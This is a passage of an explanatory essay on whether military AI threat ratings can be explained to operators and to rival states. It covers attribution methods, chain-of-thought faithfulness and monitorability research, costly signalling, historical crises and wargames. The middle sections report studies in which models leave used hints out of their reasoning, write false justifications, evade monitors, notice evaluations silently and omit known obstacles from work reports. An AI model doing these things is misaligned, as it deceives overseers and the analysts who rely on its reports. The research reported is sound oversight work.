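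The credits don't show how the inputs work together. Speed alone adds 0.20 to the score and silence alone adds 0.30. When both are present, the score rises by another 0.30, which the method splits equally between them. Another classifier might score an aircraft at 0.40 for speed alone and 0.50 for silence alone, but match the original when neither or both are present. Its credits would also be 0.35 and 0.45. But if the aircraft's transponder started to answer, the original classifier's score would fall to 0.25 and the other's only to 0.40. A defender that launches fighters at 0.30 would therefore launch them with the second classifier but not with the original. A counterfactual would have revealed this difference.

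The credits show a commander how the classifier got from 0.05 to 0.85, but not why the transponder is silent. A crew on an attack run may have switched it off, or a patrol plane's transponder may have lost power. The classifier receives the same two inputs in both cases, so the score and the credits are the same.

To judge intent, she would need to know how often attackers and harmless flights have silent transponders. If 90% of attackers and 3% of harmless flights are silent, silence has a likelihood ratio of 30. If half of the harmless flights in that area have faulty or missing transponders, the ratio is below 2. The credit of 0.45 is compatible with either ratio because it describes the classifier rather than the traffic. It is still a reason for her to query the transponder again.

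### Different credits for the same score

Early work on input scores found that they depend on the designer's choices even when the software uses the exact formula. An aircraft always has some speed, so to calculate a score "without speed" the software has to substitute another value, such as an average or the speed of a comparison aircraft. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) showed that different ways of removing an input produce different Shapley values for the same prediction.

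The figures above compare the intruder with a slow aircraft whose transponder works. If the designers instead compare it with an equally fast airliner, speed gets no credit. The score then rises from 0.25 to 0.85, and the silent transponder gets credit for the whole 0.60. Both calculations are faithful, but a commander who sees speed credited with 0.35 may think that an ordinary airliner's speed is suspicious. To interpret the number, she would need the screen to state which aircraft was used for comparison.

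The exact calculation also requires much more computation as inputs are added, because a model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of them. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose methods approximate the values by assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. The two-input classifier is not linear, because speed and silence together count for more than the sum of their separate effects. Speed and altitude are also not independent in real flights, where they tend to go together. Software that varies one without the other may have the classifier score an airliner flying at cruising speed just above the waves, a case it has probably never been given.

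### Hints that models don't mention

Many language models write a "chain of thought" before they answer. An analyst who asks one about a rival's intentions would naturally read that reasoning before deciding whether to believe the answer.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs a model not to write anything that is not part of the real reasoning and not to leave out anything that affected the answer. Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and checking whether a model that switches to A mentions the hint in its reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints in 25% of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote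 false justifications for those answers, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Model family and training method affected this rate more than size did. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the average rate was 53.9%. An officer who types "we think this is an F-14, please assess" is giving a hint of that kind, and the model may repeat his opinion with reasons that appear independent.

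Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. The count is crude, but the gap is large. A busy officer is more likely to read the final answer than several pages of working.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a model can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant answers as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same answers, such as replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. For some models, these tests classed more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning as faithful.

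They also let each model answer repeatedly. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares.

Their objection seems right about what "unfaithful" means, but it is less reassuring for an officer. On the Vincennes, the label "assumed enemy" came from a standing order about tracks out of Iran. A model that read such a label in a track's metadata could accurately describe the track's speed and course without mentioning the label. That explanation would be incomplete rather than false, but it would omit the fact most likely to make the captain doubt the rating. The metadata hints are the closest to this case, and they are among the hints that explanations rarely mentioned even with extra attempts.

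### When the written steps matter

Another test changes the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct step-by-step answers, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school maths problems, a small model called Gemma followed the error only 3.9% of the time and got the right answer without commenting on the error 94.5% of the time, which suggests that it didn't need its written reasoning. On harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error 40.9% of the time. An AI judge sorted the answers, and two people who checked 500 of them always agreed with each other about whether the model had gone wrong.

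This fits earlier work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews. Reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, but models often keep writing long after reaching an answer. Working out a rival's intentions is presumably hard, so the written steps may matter more there than in school maths. But then a false step can carry through to the conclusion, and Jia and Mu note that false steps can also come from outside, for example from a retrieved document or another AI system. A model trained specifically to reason followed far fewer of the planted errors. Their test can show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it matches the model's internal computation.

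Access to a system's written reasoning does not always help a reviewer. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model missed 19% of the violations when it reviewed records of another's actions, and 51% when it also received the full written reasoning, according to Exame. The published account does not give the number of records or explain why the reviewer missed more. In other tests, the reasoning helped reviewers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

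### What developers now say about written reasoning

Researchers from several AI companies and institutes described written reasoning as a useful but imperfect way to oversee AI, and warned that it might not last (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) was still fairly optimistic, finding that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

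OpenAI has since become more pessimistic. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that auditors needed methods beyond reading that reasoning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI also found in tests that such models can sometimes evade monitors when researchers push them to.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can pass data through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Some safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

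OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives two reasons to expect further decline. Models that are better at predicting text can work out more without writing it down, and some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

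The newest models may also give less complete reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models says they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. In a report to an intelligence analyst, such a model might leave out that clouds had spoiled a satellite pass.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and also in models they had not altered. However, text can predict an answer well without revealing what caused it. For example, explanations that always list alarming features before the word "hostile" would predict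 that label even if the classifier had reacted to the radar site instead.

### Interpretability research in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying what happens inside a model instead of what it writes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a short history. In 2023 researchers learned to link combinations of artificial neurons to concepts, and hopes were high. Over the next two years, different teams mapped the same model and got different results, concepts that had seemed precise turned out to be vague, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. Researchers have since regained some optimism and now use a collection of techniques instead of a single one.

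The most convincing results come from researchers who change something inside a model and observe the effect. When Anthropic's Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the concept "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line that would end with that word. When researchers removed the concept or inserted "green", Claude wrote something different. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also reports that the method showed that Claude sometimes faked its logic to agree with a user, which an officer would want to know. However, Jia and Mu describe this kind of tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

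A newer technique from Anthropic translates a model's internal activity into English. One component writes a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 faced a staged opportunity for blackmail and refused on ethical grounds. Its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the translations included "safety evaluation context" (The Decoder, *AI safety tests have a new problem*). The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which makes the descriptions informative but doesn't guarantee they are true, so they need their own faithfulness tests.

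Detecting a pattern inside a model is also easier than proving that the pattern affects the model's behaviour. Jia and Mu could predict fairly well from Gemma's internal activity whether it would follow a planted error, but when they altered the activity they had used for prediction, its behaviour mostly stayed the same. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says that this kind of research has yet to produce findings accepted across the field.

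### What could support a threat rating

Interpretability research can't yet give an operator a trustworthy reason within four minutes. Most of it concerns language models, and there seems to be no public study that applies it to a military threat classifier. It could be more useful to developers in the months before a system enters service, when they have time to test whether a suspicious pattern affects the ratings.

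For radar tracks, a readable model is the safest choice if it performs nearly as well as a complex one. If it doesn't, developers can at least test the explanations they add to the complex model. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a suitable test, which is to change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. An analyst could try this on a language model's assessment of a rival's military exercise by removing the report presented as decisive and asking again.

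Developers of the island's classifier could take 1,000 recorded flights for which the screen gave a steep descent as the main reason, replace the descent with level flight and run the classifier again. They should measure how far the scores fall as well as how many ratings change, because an aircraft's other behaviour may keep it above the threshold. If the classifier had instead learned to recognise one radar site, the scores would hardly change.

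## Whether an opponent can believe an explanation

Engineers can check an explanation by changing the input named as the cause and running the classifier again, but the opponent doesn't have the classifier. It has only a message, perhaps that a computer mistook a patrol plane with a broken radio for an attacker, and it must decide how far to revise its opinion of the defender.

Even if the message is true, the opponent cannot tell that from the message alone, because a defender that wanted a pretext for flying armed jets over the island would send the same one.

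### Cheap talk and costly signals

The political scientist Robert Jervis took up this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's profile, *Robert Jervis*, he distinguished signals that a state can send "on the cheap", whatever it intends, from what he called indices, which are too costly, or too much a part of what the state is, to fake. Scholars now speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

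Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why cheap talk can fail even between rational governments. In his model, state A decides how much of a disputed territory to seize, and state B then fights or gives way. A doesn't know how much B would mind a war. Suppose B can first announce what it would fight for, with no penalty for bluffing. If A seized less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, even a B that had no intention of fighting. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes as much as it would have anyway. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who could easily have asked Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but would have had no good reason to believe the answers.

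The same logic applies to peaceful messages. If the opponent stands down whenever it hears that a launch was a mistake, a hostile defender will always claim that its launch was a mistake.

There are exceptions, and Fearon notes some of them. States that deal with each other often enough can build a reputation, and in some kinds of bargaining even messages that require no sacrifice affect the outcome. A message is also easier to believe if lying would gain the sender little. If the defender says its fighters will turn back at 24 miles, the opponent will find out within minutes whether this is true, and a lie would use up some of the defender's credibility for a very small advantage.

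Deterrence requires both a threat and an assurance. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other side believes it won't be shot if it stops. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that assurance is the harder part. A state can often show resolve by doing things that only a less determined state would consider a sacrifice. But the most prominent ways of showing peaceful intentions leave even a peaceful state more vulnerable, so it hesitates to use them and ends up looking much like a hostile state. The other side may also be unable to tell which issue a friendly gesture is about. A defender that recalls its fighters might have no hostile aims toward the opponent, or it might not care much about this island.

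Yoder's argument is theoretical, but it is bad news for explanations. A defender that explains a launch afterwards is mostly trying to reassure.

### What a message is worth in numbers

One can calculate how far a message should move an opponent with the likelihood ratio used earlier for hostile ratings:

odds after the message = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose the defender moves a squadron of fighters to the island, and the opponent's leader thinks the move is equally likely to be defensive or hostile. The defender then publishes an explanation that a defensive state would always publish and a hostile state would publish 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so the leader's belief that the move is defensive should rise from 50% to 53%. If the defender instead supplies evidence that the leader can check, and that a defensive state could always produce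 but a hostile state could produce only 20% of the time, the ratio is 5 and his belief should rise to 83%.

The result also depends on what he thought to begin with.

| Belief beforehand that the move is defensive | After the published explanation | After the checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 80% | 82% | 95% |

Someone who was already fairly sure an attack was coming will still think it more likely than not after seeing good evidence against it. This is a reason to build trust before a crisis, when beliefs are nearer the middle of the table.

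The 83% figure holds only if a defensive state always releases the evidence. It may refuse because the evidence would reveal how its sensors work. If a defensive state releases it only 40% of the time and a hostile state still does so 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 2 and the leader's belief that the state is defensive rises only to 67%. Silence is then weak evidence of hostility. A defensive state stays silent 60% of the time and a hostile one 80%, so a leader who receives nothing should lower his belief from 50% to 43%.

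An opponent can verify the evidence in an explanation and still not know whether the defender is sincere. If the defender says that the patrol plane was descending and not answering its radio, the opponent can confirm both from its own crew. But because these facts are true, a defender looking for a pretext would be about as likely to cite them as a sincere one. The opponent would learn more from things that a state preparing an attack could not easily arrange, such as tanker aircraft staying on the ground or reservists remaining at home, but these don't explain the classifier's rating.

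AI may make some evidence less convincing. *Undermining Mental Proof* argues that people prove private facts, such as their intentions, through observable actions, and that AI can weaken these proofs by making the actions easier. Faking a detailed technical report on why a classifier failed, with logs and charts, might once have taken a team of engineers. Suppose a state that isn't hostile would always produce such a report. If language models let a hostile state produce one 50% of the time instead of 20%, a leader who starts out 50% sure that the other state isn't hostile should end up 67% sure instead of 83%. Governments have always had staff who could write plausible documents, though, so the change may be smaller than it would be for a job applicant's cover letter.

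Real leaders don't do this arithmetic, and they make predictable mistakes. Snyder writes that in Jervis's account they tend to see what they expect to see. They overestimate how far a rival intends the harm it causes, and underestimate how far it is reacting to their own actions. This is perhaps the best argument for explaining a launch to the opponent, whose commanders may not have realised how their silent, descending aircraft looked from the island. A message that tells them can make them consider a possibility they had missed, though it will not prove that the defender is peaceful.

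### Four ways to make a signal costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more by distinguishing when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in a brief for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

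| Signal | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Testing facilities, licensing rules |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can offset the cost by keeping its word | More interpretable models |

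Quek's example of a reducible cost is a civil defence programme. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money at once, but if it carries out its threat and fights, the shelters reduce its losses. This makes the threat more believable even if the shelters don't help it win.

Interpretable models fit this pattern less neatly than the table suggests. A defender that buys an interpretable classifier spends money at the start and may lose some accuracy, but it recovers part of this through fewer false alarms. A state planning to attack also wants fewer false alarms, so the purchase does little to reassure an opponent worried about aggression. It may reassure an opponent worried about accidents, because it probably shows that the defender takes errors seriously.

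Disclosing a real secret might make an explanation more credible. If the defender reveals the range at which its radar can measure a descent, the opponent could exploit this in a war. A state about to start that war would lose more by revealing the range than one that expects peace, so the disclosure gives the opponent some evidence that the defender is not planning to attack. However, the disclosure could seriously harm the defender if war does come, and the opponent must be able to tell that the secret is genuine.

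There is some experimental evidence that costly signals make threats more credible. In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an invented Country X that threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant read about one of four kinds of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and judged how likely X was to carry out its threat. All four kinds made the threat more credible at a cost of 10, but only the reducible kind did at a cost of 2. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how resolved the members thought a state was. But how credible they found the signals depended on their foreign-policy views, so a defender can't know how credible a signal will be without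 knowing who will receive it.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In an earlier experiment by Quek, receivers were as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one. He also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that the fear of punishment by voters mattered. All of these studies are about threats, so they don't show whether paying a cost makes an apology or an assurance more believable.

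Even a believable signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a state may no longer find its promise worth keeping once it has become much stronger, and that its leaders or their aims may change. Both problems are milder in a dispute over one island, where much less is at stake, but a classifier can also change. If the defender explains in March how its system rates silent aircraft and retrains the system in April, the opponent is relying on an explanation of software that is no longer in use.

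### Cuba, Iraq and Ukraine

The United States has published intelligence several times to convince others of what a rival was doing. Three cases show who believes such disclosures and how much difference it makes when they do.

On 25 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council reconnaissance photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador had just declined to say whether the missiles were there. America's main allies accepted the evidence, and Charles de Gaulle reportedly told John F. Kennedy's envoy that he didn't need to see it. Nikita Khrushchev had sent the missiles, so he already knew they were there.

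During the Cuban missile crisis, neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy knew how far the other would go, and photographs couldn't show them. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites military scholars who argue that Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, not whether the missiles were in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and moved the families of American personnel out of the base at Guantanamo. Jervis thought the blockade could have been a bluff, and Soviet sources suggest that it did not immediately persuade Khrushchev to back down. Quek describes the intelligence that Khrushchev received just before he proposed a settlement by letter on 26 October. It included an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, a higher state of alert for American forces, and an American journalist's leak that an intervention in Cuba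 was close.

The crisis also ended in a bargain, in which Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Even in this case, the most successful of the three, the disclosure mainly influenced third parties.

On 5 February 2003, US secretary of state Colin Powell presented the American case on Iraq to the UN Security Council. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite pictures and drawings of mobile weapons laboratories. The presentation convinced many Americans, but France, Germany and Russia wanted UN inspectors to continue their work. American forces invaded in March, and investigators later found no stockpiles of the weapons Powell had described. Years later, an Iraqi defector who was a main source for the laboratories admitted that he had made them up. Powell's evidence was detailed and appeared verifiable, but few people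 in the room could check the parts that mattered.

Powell was helping Washington build a case for force, which is not quite deterrence. Iraq's own explanation is a more useful precedent. In December 2002 its government gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages, saying that it no longer had banned weapons. This was largely true on the main point, but the American government didn't believe it. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and an Iraq with hidden weapons would have submitted much the same document, so the declaration had a likelihood ratio near 1.

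In late 2021 and early 2022 the United States published intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, including a warning that it might stage a fake attack as a pretext. French and German officials were sceptical that a full invasion was coming, and Ukraine's president complained that the warnings were causing panic. On 17 February 2022 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the Security Council he knew some people doubted American intelligence because of earlier failures. Russia denied the claims and invaded a week later.

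The American evidence was right this time, and publishing it probably helped Western governments agree on sanctions quickly. It did not deter Vladimir Putin, who learned only that Washington knew his plans. Joe Biden had said that he was not considering sending American troops to fight in Ukraine unilaterally, so Putin learned nothing from the disclosure about America's willingness to fight. The disclosure may have prevented Russia from using one or two pretexts, but nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether it delayed the attack.

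In all three cases Washington disclosed facts about its opponent, who usually knew them better than Washington did, whereas the defender of the island would be disclosing facts about itself. The opponent could therefore learn more from the defender's explanation than Moscow could from Stevenson's photographs. But the defender would also be in Iraq's position, asking a suspicious rival to take its word about something the rival can't inspect.

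### Missiles that inspectors could measure

Arms-control treaties dealt with this problem through inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Neither side had to trust the other, because experts from both could check the measurement against an agreed standard.

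Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, argue that AI has no such measurement and that interpretability research can't yet supply one. Software is easy to copy and change, civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart, and private companies build much of it. They compare AI to biological research, where similar obstacles have for decades kept states from agreeing on formal verification. A sufficiently advanced model might also behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards.

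Their argument covers whole models and everything these might do. Checking one explanation of one launch seems a smaller task. The defender could hand over the recorded radar track and let the opponent run it through the classifier, to confirm that it really does produce 0.87. Even this is harder than it sounds:

- The opponent would need a copy of the classifier and could then practise against it until it found a flight path that scored low. A neutral laboratory could hold the copy instead, if both states trusted one.
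- The defender would have to show that this was the version in use that night, and that nobody had edited the track.
- If the copy did return 0.87, the opponent would know what the software had done. It still wouldn't know whether the officers launched because of that score or had orders to launch anyway.

The third point would still apply even if interpretability research solved every technical problem, because the opponent wants to know the defender's intentions, and the classifier doesn't contain them.

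Like the optimists, Fujimoto and Benz worry about a government that can't explain its own system's mistake. They cite the policy researcher Chris Meserole, who thinks a crisis would be extremely hard to calm if a rival mistook an AI accident for aggression. They add that a government that can't explain a failure also can't promise that it won't happen again, which badly damages trust. This seems right, and it is the strongest reason for a defender to want a faithful explanation before it contacts the rival. However, a rival may believe the explanation and still be angry. Just Security reports research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of a lethal mistake by an AI-directed system than of one by a person, because they want to punish the rival for leaving such a decision to a machine.

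Political conditions are also unfavourable for inspection. Critics of arms control object that openness exposes a state's weaknesses. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Hotlines, notifications and exercises

Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now they suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Three of these measures could partly substitute for inspection.

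A hotline lets leaders talk within minutes. CSET notes that the United States benefited from setting one up with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Most of what leaders say on a hotline would be just as easy to say if it were false, but it can still help if both want to avoid an accidental war. For example, the defender can say which way its fighters will turn, and the opponent can watch them do it. A hotline is much less useful when one side is lying about something that takes weeks to check.

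Notification means telling the other side before doing something alarming. Norway did this before its rocket launch in 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. A state could also give notice that it is connecting a new AI system to its air defences, without revealing how the system works. The opponent might then tell its pilots to take extra care with their radios for a few weeks.

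CSET suggests including costly signals in tabletop exercises and talks with allies and competitors, so that each side learns how the other interprets them. The defender and the opponent could rehearse the case of the patrol plane with the broken radio. This would help the opponent predict how the defender's officers behave, although a defender that planned to attack could also behave well in rehearsals.

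These measures depend on each other. An exercise gives the people at both ends of a hotline a shared vocabulary, and a record of honest notifications makes the next call easier to believe. They also take time to establish, so a state can't improvise them in the four minutes before an aircraft crosses the line.

### What rivals have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. The statement covers who decides, but not what they see on their screens, how far they may rely on an AI system's rating, or whether they must be able to explain that rating to each other. The statement is also weak evidence of what either government does, because one that had automated its launch decisions could have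 signed it just as easily. It may still help officials in each government who object to automation, because they can now quote their own leader.

Since then the two governments have turned to AI incidents more generally. After Donald Trump's state visit in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. Early reports were unclear about how much they had settled. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. China's foreign ministry then said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a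 dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Trump and Xi were due to take the idea further at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Before leaving for China, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Of these aims, sharing testing practice is the closest to explainability. If each side knows how the other tests its models, it can better judge a later claim that a model malfunctioned. But Bessent was talking about advanced models in general, and a classifier for radar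 tracks might not count as one.

Much about the channel was still open on the eve of the meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The most relevant concern here came from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes. He wrote that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Even an alert that arrived within a minute could leave the receiver at 53%.

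The governments may not have the facts to send. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Chinese authorities have broad power over technology companies, but several agencies share oversight. The gap may be smaller for military systems, which the armed forces run themselves. It would still matter if a contractor supplied a classifier and only the contractor's engineers could work out why it had failed.

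Agreements that involve more states require less of each. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI, affirming that international law applies and asking governments for their views. The UN's newer Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), covers only non-military uses. The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023 to discuss responsible military AI, have produced non-binding declarations. China endorsed the first but not the second, a "Blueprint for Action" agreed in Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the third, in Spain in February 2026.

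The Seoul blueprint says that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI systems. As in the NATO and American principles, these personnel are the state's own. The blueprint also encourages confidence-building measures and exchanges of information between states, but it doesn't ask a state to explain a particular output to a rival.

None of these texts appears to require that. The US-China channel would be the easiest place to start, because the two governments still have to decide what an alert should contain. They could leave out the classifier's reasons and include the conduct that set off the response, the responding forces' orders, and the time at which those forces will withdraw. The receiver could check the conduct against its own records straight away and the withdrawal time by watching its radar.

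## How players in crisis games react to a rival's unknown AI

A leader who receives an alert about a rival's malfunctioning AI will probably know very little about that AI. This might make the leader more cautious, or more inclined to assume the worst and act first. No well-documented crisis has depended on which way a leader reacted, so researchers have studied the question with wargames and, more recently, with language models that play national leaders.

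### Twenty-nine players and a rival called Purple

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) describes two tabletop exercises that the think tank ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They all played leaders of Green, a nuclear power whose treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple.

The organisers split the players at random into two groups, in separate rooms. Both groups got the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims, except for one intelligence estimate. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its national security system. The other knew that Purple had such AI, but not how much it had or how Purple used it. Purple followed a hidden script and escalated regardless of what the players did.

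In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures at six levels of severity. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players then chose a military response and which part of Purple's command network to hit. In the third round, Purple struck across the region, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

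The two groups behaved alike on most measures. CSIS found no significant difference in their mix of first-round responses, the average severity of those responses, or the parts of Purple's network they wanted to attack. The groups' ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation, on a six-point scale, also did not differ significantly in the second or third round.

In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response ten times, and the others chose it four times. These responses were mostly diplomatic and intelligence measures, and the informed players reasoned that an AI-assisted network would pick up even a weak signal. The uninformed players preferred the third level, which made up 60% of their choices and 36% of the informed players'. CSIS interprets this preference as an attempt to test Purple's abilities and resolve.

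The only statistically significant difference between the groups came in the third round. Informed players ordered limited strikes and spoke of signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, so that both sides could still back out. Uninformed players chose heavier conventional attacks. They argued that Green had to "escalate to de-escalate", and CSIS thinks they were making up for what they didn't know about Purple's AI. The informed group talked more about the danger of a limited nuclear strike, so greater fear of nuclear war doesn't seem to explain the uninformed group's heavier attacks.

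### How much the CSIS result can support

If the third-round result is right, not knowing about a rival's AI makes leaders more aggressive once fighting has started. Schelling's argument implies that they would be more cautious. But there are several reasons not to rely heavily on the third-round result.

CSIS reports at least six significance tests. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time.

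The first-round contrasts are weaker still. The percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, or 13 players choosing three options each, so the counts may leave out a few of the 29 players. If the choices were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as ten to four about 14% of the time, and one as wide as 23 to 14 (the counts behind 60% and 36%) about 7% of the time. But the choices were not independent, because each player made three of them and the players in each room discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive player could have influenced a whole group.

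The briefings may also have differed in more than one way, since CSIS describes the capabilities in the informed group as "known and balanced". Players who learn that a rival's AI is about as good as their own may relax because the two sides are balanced, rather than because they know the rival's capability. A third group, told that Purple was well ahead, would help separate the effect of balance from the effect of knowledge. CSIS recommends testing more levels of capability, with more players and more non-Americans.

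The game's main limitation as evidence about explanations is that CSIS varied what players knew about how much AI Purple had, not whether Purple explained what its AI did. Neither group received reasons for any of the AI's outputs.

The uninformed players said they wanted each side to understand the other's AI better, and thought this would make the crisis more stable. That suggests leaders would welcome more openness, but these players never received the information, so their answers don't show how they would have used it.

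### Two exercises without a comparison

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier RAND wargame to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might affect deterrence. According to RAND's summary, reprinted by DefenceTalk, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve.

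Giving a machine more freedom to fire is a way of putting pressure on a rival by raising the risk of a disaster for both sides, which Schelling compared to rocking a boat that both are sitting in. However, the rival has to find out about the setting and believe it, and a software setting can't be seen from outside. A state that relied on this signal would have to explain at least how much freedom its system has to fire.

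The RAND findings come from a single game, and the summary mentions no comparison group that played the same crisis with slower systems. The findings support the claim that fast autonomous systems can escalate a conflict in ways players didn't intend, but they can't show how often this would happen or whether the same players would have avoided it without the machines. RAND also expects future machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result.

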